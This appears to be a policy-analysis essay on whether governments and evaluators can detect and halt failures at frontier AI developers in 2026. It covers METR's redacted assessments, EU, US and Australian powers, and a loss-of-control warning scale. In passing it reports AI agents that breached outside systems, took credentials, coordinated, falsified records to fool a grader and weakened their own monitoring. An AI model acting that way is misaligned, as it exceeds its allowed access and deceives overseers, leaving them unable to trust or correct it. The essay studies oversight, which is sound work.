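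The government announced firmer plans the same day. The proposed requirements include risk assessments, incident reports and third-party evaluation of models, which a new regulator would enforce (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The legislation is due in 2027.

### Judging it: who sees the evidence

An incident report contains what the developer chose to include. An outsider needs access to the underlying evidence to judge whether the report is right. The Australian review notes that developers know far more than anyone else about what their models do.

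In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, desks in the office and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

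Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews, took no payment, and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

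METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, the company could remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, but the removals leave readers with very little evidence for checking METR's conclusion.

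The arrangement did produce an unwelcome finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set. A company reviewing its own work could easily have resolved that uncertainty in its own favor.

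In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Four organisations bring more kinds of expertise than one, and can notice each other's mistakes. The weak point is the scope. OpenAI's scope for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, left out the company's own response. Investigators can't examine what a fixed scope leaves out, and a delay can make a finding too late to affect the decision it bears on. METR's access at Anthropic makes it easier to follow an unexpected lead, but six people can read only a tiny part of what a large company produces, and they can't publish the evidence Anthropic removes.

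Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Similar ties might require an accountant to decline an audit.

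The charge about independence is the weakest of these, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. The charge about authority is much harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners also keep most of what they learn secret, but they report to an authority that can see all of it and order the bank to change. METR's main power is to publish what it finds, and each redaction weakens that power.

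A better arrangement would be to send the unredacted version to a government body that must keep it confidential. The EU is closest to this. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to it, including its source code, though it would need enough skilled staff to use that access.

### Compelling a response

In the United States, the main federal arrangement is a set of promises that companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google,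 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire those auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they are presumably meant to audit against. The bigger limitation is that the commitments are voluntary. Missing a deadline would embarrass a company and annoy the White House, which may be enough to make it hire an auditor but is less likely to make it withdraw a profitable model.

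Few authorities can order a developer to take a model out of service. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Under SB 53, California can seek at most $1 million per violation, and the law does not give the state power to take a model out of service. The kill-switch bill in Congress would let the federal government order a shutdown, but it has not passed.

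The European power is also limited, because withdrawing a model from the market stops its sale but not its use inside the company. The failures of 2026 occurred during internal use, which is also where the Hugging Face attack began.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to fill that gap. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

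A waiting period helps only if people use it to look for failures, and look faster than they did in 2026. If a new model had behaved as the Medicare agent did on the first day of a 60-day wait, and everyone had taken as long as they did in 2026, OpenAI would have found the breach with six days left, and Services Australia would have heard 23 days after the wait ended. With a 90-day wait, Services Australia would have heard a week before the end, but the Prime Minister's office would have heard two days after it. Anthropic's fourth incident took about seven months to find, longer than any wait of 60 to 90 days.

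David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself instead of the public, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because evaluators, assessments and legal reviews cost a rich company little relative to its revenue and could keep smaller rivals out. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it less than competitors that have none.

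Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would first delay whichever company had one, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic. The power to block training would also apply to Anthropic. Knowing why someone proposed a rule also doesn't help much in judging whether it would work. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, having the government choose and pay the evaluators, and letting people without a stake in the industry set the thresholds. If the companies supported the law but fought those three provisions, Sacks's reading would be much more convincing.

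### Do the warning levels have usable thresholds?

An authority with the power to intervene still has to know when to use it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a warning system for the Institute for Security and Technology, based on a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, which is a documented case of it. They list seven indicators:

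- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to escape human control
- deception, meaning the systematic creation of false beliefs in humans
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training tasks but turns out to be the wrong one elsewhere
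- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

The indications then determine a level from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers multiple incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed and corrective measures don't work.

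An official can judge such a scale by whether two people with the same facts would choose the same level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the current level is, but the failures of 2026 make good test cases.

| Failure | Lowest defensible level | Highest defensible level |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 1, because the agent was in internal training or evaluation | 2, as an isolated incident on a real system |
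| Hugging Face attack | 1, for the same reason | 4, because three or more indicators converged |
| OpenAI's agents weakening its monitoring | 2, as two isolated incidents | 4, because the behaviour undermined a safety mechanism |

The scale is not yet usable as a trigger, because the best-documented incident of the year could be rated anywhere from 1 to 4. This is partly because the levels depend on words such as "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread", with no numbers attached. The conditions for each level are also joined by semicolons and "and/or", so it isn't clear whether a case has to meet all of them.

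The scale's only numerical thresholds are two or more indicators for Level 3 and three or more for Level 4, and even these depend on how behaviours are labelled. The Hugging Face agents showed two indicators by taking credentials and coordinating with one another. Their falsified records would be a third if they count as deception, but the definition of deception concerns false beliefs in humans, and the agents were trying to fool an automated grader. How the records are classified could therefore determine whether the incident is rated Level 3 or Level 4.

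One better threshold could start Level 3 when two developers disclose, within 90 days of each other, that their agents entered outsiders' systems without permission, whether or not the agents were in a test. The 90-day window is arbitrary, but anyone could apply it. Under this rule, Level 3 would have begun on July 30, 2026, when Anthropic disclosed its first incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The rule would miss incidents that companies keep quiet, so it would depend on a duty to report them.

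Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that any such scale has limits. By Level 4, the systems involved may already be in wide use, and at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain a problem after noticing it. An official who waits for clear evidence of Level 4 could easily act too late, which makes the vagueness of Levels 2 and 3 more serious.

### Planning for an emergency

A year earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommends that governments and developers detect incidents using a shared definition of loss of control, standard tests and a way to track large amounts of computing power. Developers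 also need protocols for escalating warnings, which they should practise regularly, while governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. To contain an incident, developers need measures they can apply quickly and adapt to the case.

As of December 2026, governments and developers have acted on some of this. California and the EU have reporting rules, and OpenAI has its new rule for pausing work after a serious alert. There is still no shared definition. The recommendations explain how to write an emergency plan, but an official could not use them as one today. A usable plan would need a trigger, a named person who can decide, a list of steps that person may take without asking anyone, and a contact at each developer who can stop a model at any hour.

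The Medicare case suggests that the contacts might be the easiest improvement. If OpenAI had called a duty officer who knew whom to tell, the government could have saved most of its nine days without any new law. A government could also use the same list of contacts when it sees an attack and needs to know whose agents are behind it.

However, a plan can't make up for late detection. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices, and they point out that detection depends mostly on developers' own testing and monitoring.

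### Lost, or never established

The break condition for lost external control covers two situations when applied to a particular authority. The authority has *lost* control if it could once learn of a failure in time, examine evidence the developer couldn't withhold, and issue an order that took effect, but has since lost at least one of these abilities and has no clear way to regain it. If it could never do all three, it never had control.

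Australia is in the second situation. In June 2026 it did not specifically require AI developers to report such failures, and it had no access to OpenAI's records and no AI regulator, so the breach did not reduce its control. The US federal government is mostly in the same position, since it relies on voluntary commitments. California will hear about the most serious incidents but can't stop a model. The EU has the most control, at least on paper, over models on its market, but even the EU's control is doubtful for models that run only inside a company.

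Where control was never established, a legislature can create it, and the companies are still cooperating. OpenAI reported the breach, apologised and set up an Australian taskforce, and Anthropic let METR publish its disagreement. A new law might not help if control has been lost, because orders would no longer work.

Several events would be evidence that outside authorities had lost the ability to see or intervene. A developer might keep a model in service after the Commission had ordered the model's withdrawal and fined the developer. An order might come after a developer had published the weights, when no one could carry it out. Evaluators might lose access just as their findings became more serious. A less obvious sign would be that a regulator could no longer read the evidence without help from the models it was judging. The Hugging Face investigators were partly in this position, but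 they could still check samples by hand.

Outside control can also become harder to establish the longer it is delayed. If models' reasoning becomes harder to read, as AISI's measurements suggest, a regulator that opens in 2028 will have less to examine than one that opens in 2027. Businesses will also depend on the models more by then, so any order to stop them would be more disruptive.

An authority can test how quickly it could intervene by running an exercise. A developer reports an invented incident without warning, and officials time how long it takes for someone with the power to order a halt to get the evidence and reach a person who can carry out the order. If they find that nobody has that power, faster communication won't help, and the legislature has to act first.
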